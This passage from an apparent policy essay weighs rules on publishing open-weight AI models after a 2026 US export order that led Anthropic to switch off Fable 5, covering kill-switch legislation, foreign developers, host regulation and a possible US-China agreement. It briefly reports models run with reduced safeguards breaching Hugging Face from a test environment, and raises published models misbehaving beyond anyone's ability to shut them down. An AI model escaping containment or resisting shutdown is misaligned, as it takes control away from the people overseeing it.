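The US government can act quickly against a closed model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, it issued an order to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off worldwide. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, the order was the first export control on particular AI models rather than chips.

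If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order would have shut down little beyond Anthropic's own service. Anyone who had downloaded the model in those three days could have kept using it, as could anyone they gave a copy to. Lifting the order was equally simple, because Anthropic held the only copies and could switch them back on.

Anthropic called the June order disproportionate and said that other models, including GPT-5.5, had the same abilities. About 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse it, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. The Next Web observes that supporters of open weights say much the same about a ban on Chinese models. But the June order also took Fable 5 away from attackers, at least for a few weeks, whereas a ban on American companies' use of Kimi K3 would take it away from defenders while attackers kept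 their copies.

Users in other countries saw the government's power to withdraw a model as a danger in itself. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own machines and keep open-weight models as a hedge. Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, the day after Fable 5 became unavailable, and the Commerce Department could not have taken it away from a ministry that had downloaded it. This permanence makes a published model dependable for the ministry, though it also makes the model dangerous if criminals have it.

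In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). No developer can do this to copies on other people's machines, so unless the law covered only the developer's own servers, it would effectively ban publishing the most powerful models.

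### A developer in Beijing

Every national rule is weakened by developers abroad who don't have to follow it. Moonshot, for example, can publish from Beijing even if American law restricts the company in Texas. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely release a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

A short formula shows how much this matters. Let a be the level of the best model that American developers would publish without a rule, b the level of the best one published elsewhere, and t the highest level that an American rule allows. With the rule in force, the best model that attackers can download is at level

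max(min(a, t), b)

Without the rule, the level would be max(a, b). The rule lowers the level only when a is higher than both b and t, and even the strictest rule can't lower it below b. In 2026 b was higher than a because Chinese developers published the best open-weight models, so even a strict American rule would not have changed the level of the best downloadable model. It might still have left attackers with fewer models to choose from.

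The rule would have more effect on a model more capable than any published elsewhere. If an American company wanted to release the weights of its best closed model, blocking the release would keep that level of ability out of attackers' hands until a foreign developer caught up, which might take four to seven months on AISI's figures. That delay would be a real benefit, though much smaller than that of a lasting limit.

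Congress could extend the rule by regulating hosts. An American cloud company is subject to American law whatever model it runs, so Congress could require it to check its customers and watch for abuse when it offers any highly capable model. Few people can run Kimi K3 themselves, and Tse and colleagues argue that the cost of serving and fine-tuning the largest models limits the danger mostly to well-resourced attackers. But an attacker can use a host in another country, and GLM-5.3 is much smaller than K3. Regulating hosts would probably stop some opportunists but not a determined gang.

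Woodward and Rogoyski also think regulators pay too much attention to release and too little to how organisations deploy and contain AI. Their example is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it wrongly believed was isolated. A rule on publication would not have prevented the breach. Their argument supports a duty on people who run models to contain them, but this wouldn't help with criminals, who don't want to contain their models.

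Another way is to agree on common limits with China, as Amodei hopes to do for biological weapons. Each government could test its own developers' models against a shared threshold and stop those that failed. Anyone could easily detect a breach by downloading and testing a published model, but only after its release, so the agreement would depend on both governments stopping developers beforehand. Beijing's draft export rules would allow it to do this because they require a licence for the largest models, although the licence for open release is nearly automatic.

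Biology is the best subject for such an agreement, partly because neither government gains much from letting criminals have biological weapons. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach because both countries' intelligence services use hacking themselves. An agreement between two governments would not cover developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, unless other countries joined.

Chinese developers might show restraint without an agreement. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is the best evidence that at least one of them takes the problem seriously. It treats release as irreversible and adopts "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A developer judges how close a model is to a line by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope.

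The framework is voluntary and isn't meant to settle when a developer should keep its weights secret. It appeared about three months after GLM-5.3, so that model's release doesn't show whether Z.ai will follow it. A better test will be whether Z.ai holds back a future model when its rivals are ready to publish similar ones. Tse and colleagues also leave out the risk of losing control of a model, because they see no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse. Their view is debatable, since nobody can switch off every copy of a published model that starts to misbehave.

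Finally, governments could assume that dangerous models will spread and prepare for them. Testing closed models helps them prepare, even if it never stops a foreign release. When a closed American model first shows a dangerous skill, defenders can expect an open-weight model to have it within months. They can use that time to repair software, ideally with the closed model's help. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks known by August 2026 had mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so even ordinary maintenance would have helped.

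A few months' warning is much less useful against biological threats than against hacking. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use, as evidence that defending against a new virus takes years even in the best case. Governments would have to start preparing well before any model could help make such a virus. Preparation therefore can't replace an agreement with China when the threat is biological, though for hacking it may be more useful than any limit on publication.

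### Whether testing protects the largest companies

Advocates of open models fear that these rules would leave a few companies in control of AI, because small companies can't afford the lawyers, testers and months of delay that a company with billions of dollars can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023, which makes it easy to portray licensing as a way for leading companies to keep competitors out.

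The cost to customers could be large. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* cites a study that found closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. The study estimated that switching to open models could have saved businesses and consumers $24.8 billion in 2025. The forum calls the evidence of added risk from open models limited and partly speculative. The South Korean bank breaches and GLM-5.3's results on exploits have since weakened this argument, but it still has force in biology, where nobody has shown how much a published model would help an attacker.

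Supporters of testing answer that most companies would never face a test. The FRONTIER Act's rules start at 10²⁶ calculations, and a company that can afford this much computing can probably afford a safety report. CAISI could also run the tests at public expense. These answers address the concern about start-ups that build on existing models or train small ones, but they are less convincing for a company that wants to compete at the frontier by publishing its weights.

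Such a company would be at a disadvantage even under a fair test. Two equally capable models could get different results because the closed one has safeguards that its customers can't remove and the published one doesn't. The rule would then favour closed developers at the highest level of ability, which reflects a real difference in risk but still reduces competition. A fixed limit would also affect more open models each year as they improved, making the choice between competition and control harder. Regulators could raise the limit if better defences or tamper-resistant models were developed.

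Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* objects that restricting American releases would not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. This is likely if the capability limit is low enough to block models that only match GLM-5.3. A limit that blocked only models well beyond anything already published would leave American companies free to compete with Qwen and Kimi. But it would have to rise whenever a Chinese developer published something better, so it would restrict little. A government could keep the limit fixed only by getting China to accept it too.

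Secrecy makes the complaint about large companies worse than it needs to be. The White House previewed its framework mainly to the biggest developers, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that it largely left out open-source developers. A coalition from the left and the right has asked the administration to publish the framework. Some details of a hacking test have to stay private, or developers could train their models to pass it. But the government could tell the company in Texas which abilities it considers too dangerous without revealing the test. Before spending a year and a billion dollars on training, the company could then decide whether to publish its model.
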